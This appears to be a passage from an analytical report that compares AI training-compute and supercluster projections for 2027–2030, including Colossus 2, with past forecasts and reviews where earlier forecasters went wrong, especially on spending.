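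The study also left open whether anyone would pay for such a run, which Epoch said would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so "feasible by 2030" is a weaker claim than a forecast that the run will happen. The middle case in the previous section reaches only 5.8e28 FLOP in mid-2030, well within most of these ranges.

Pilz and colleagues projected the largest single machine rather than the largest training run. They extended their measured trends to June 2030 and got a system with 2e22 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI gives the capacity of Colossus 2 as 1.5 million H100-equivalents but doesn't name a number format, so the format must be checked before the machine is compared with this projection.

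If Epoch compared the chips in 16 bits, Colossus 2 has a 16-bit peak of 1.5e21 FLOP/s. Using 8 bits instead would make no difference for the GB200, which is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in both formats, but the GB300 is faster in 4 bits. If Epoch used the measure from its price-performance data, which multiplies operations by bits, and all the chips are GB300s, the 16-bit peak is 1.0e21 FLOP/s. The table uses both values and assumes that all the chips are GB200s or GB300s.

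| | Colossus, March 2025 | Trend for November 2026 | Colossus 2 | Projected for June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | 2.0e20 | 9e20 | 1.0e21–1.5e21 | 2e22 |
| AI chips | 200,000 | 440,000 | 400,000–600,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $20 billion | About $25 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 0.3 GW | 0.95 GW | About 1 GW | 9 GW |

Colossus 2 is above the trend line using the higher figure and roughly on it using the lower one. The cost is a rough estimate based on Epoch's figure of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt site, assuming 65% of that goes on hardware. Growth of 2.1- to 2.3-fold a year from here would be enough to reach 2e22 FLOP/s on time. Meta's Hyperion, due to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, would also be close to the line.

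For the projection to hold, power would still have to grow ninefold and hardware cost eightfold in under four years. Pilz and colleagues thought power was the most likely obstacle. The projected cost of $200 billion is also above the $140 billion at which spending levels off in Nesov's argument for a slowdown.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also projects a cost of $200 billion for the largest cluster in 2030 in its median scenario. The agreement adds little confidence, because both projections extend similar historical trends. In the paper's conservative scenario, investment levels off after disappointing progress, and the largest cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion. Colossus 2 has probably come close to that cost four years early, although a company could still decide not to build anything larger.

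The compute forecast that accompanied the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025 projected that the world's supply of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. That rate implies 19 million at the end of 2025, close to Epoch's estimate of 20 million for that date. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the total at the end of 2026 will be about a quarter above the forecast. These figures test the forecast of total supply, but not the forecast of the share used for training.

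The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. That is only twice the compute used to train Grok 4. The previous section's fast and middle cases pass this threshold by early 2026, and the slow case reaches it around the deadline. Colossus 2 could complete a training run of that size in three to four weeks at 40% utilisation.

Disclosure is the harder condition to meet. The model has to be public by 31 May 2027, and only a developer's statement or an estimate from Epoch counts, unless Epoch stops publishing estimates. A developer may already have trained such a model without a statement or estimate being published. A negative result would therefore be weak evidence that compute had stopped growing, and a forecaster should give "yes" a lower probability than the training run having taken place.

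### The factor forecasters missed most often

Since 2020, forecasters have most often been wrong about spending, usually by expecting too little. The tournament participants' forecasts and Epoch's trend for large systems were both far too low, and CSET expected a slowdown before the largest increase in spending began. Cotra was the main exception, as her figure for 2025 was too high by a factor of two. Her error on algorithms was larger than any of these spending errors, but most of the other projections gave no figure for algorithmic progress, so there are too few cases to call that a pattern.

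Low spending forecasts were reasonable in 2022. The record for training compute had barely risen between 2018 and 2021, ChatGPT did not yet exist, and no company had earned much from a large language model. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 made a run costing more than $35 million clearly affordable, but forecasters could not know that customers would soon give companies a reason to spend ten times that.

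Cotra, Lohn and Musser underestimated how much computing a dollar would buy, while the 2021 essay greatly overestimated it. Forecasts of how many chips a developer could use were too low when they assumed that the limits of existing software or of a single chip would limit the whole cluster.

These errors don't justify raising every current projection. Forecasters in 2022 had recently seen a lull, whereas the projections for 2030 extrapolate from a boom. The largest error so far, OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, came from extending a period of very fast growth.
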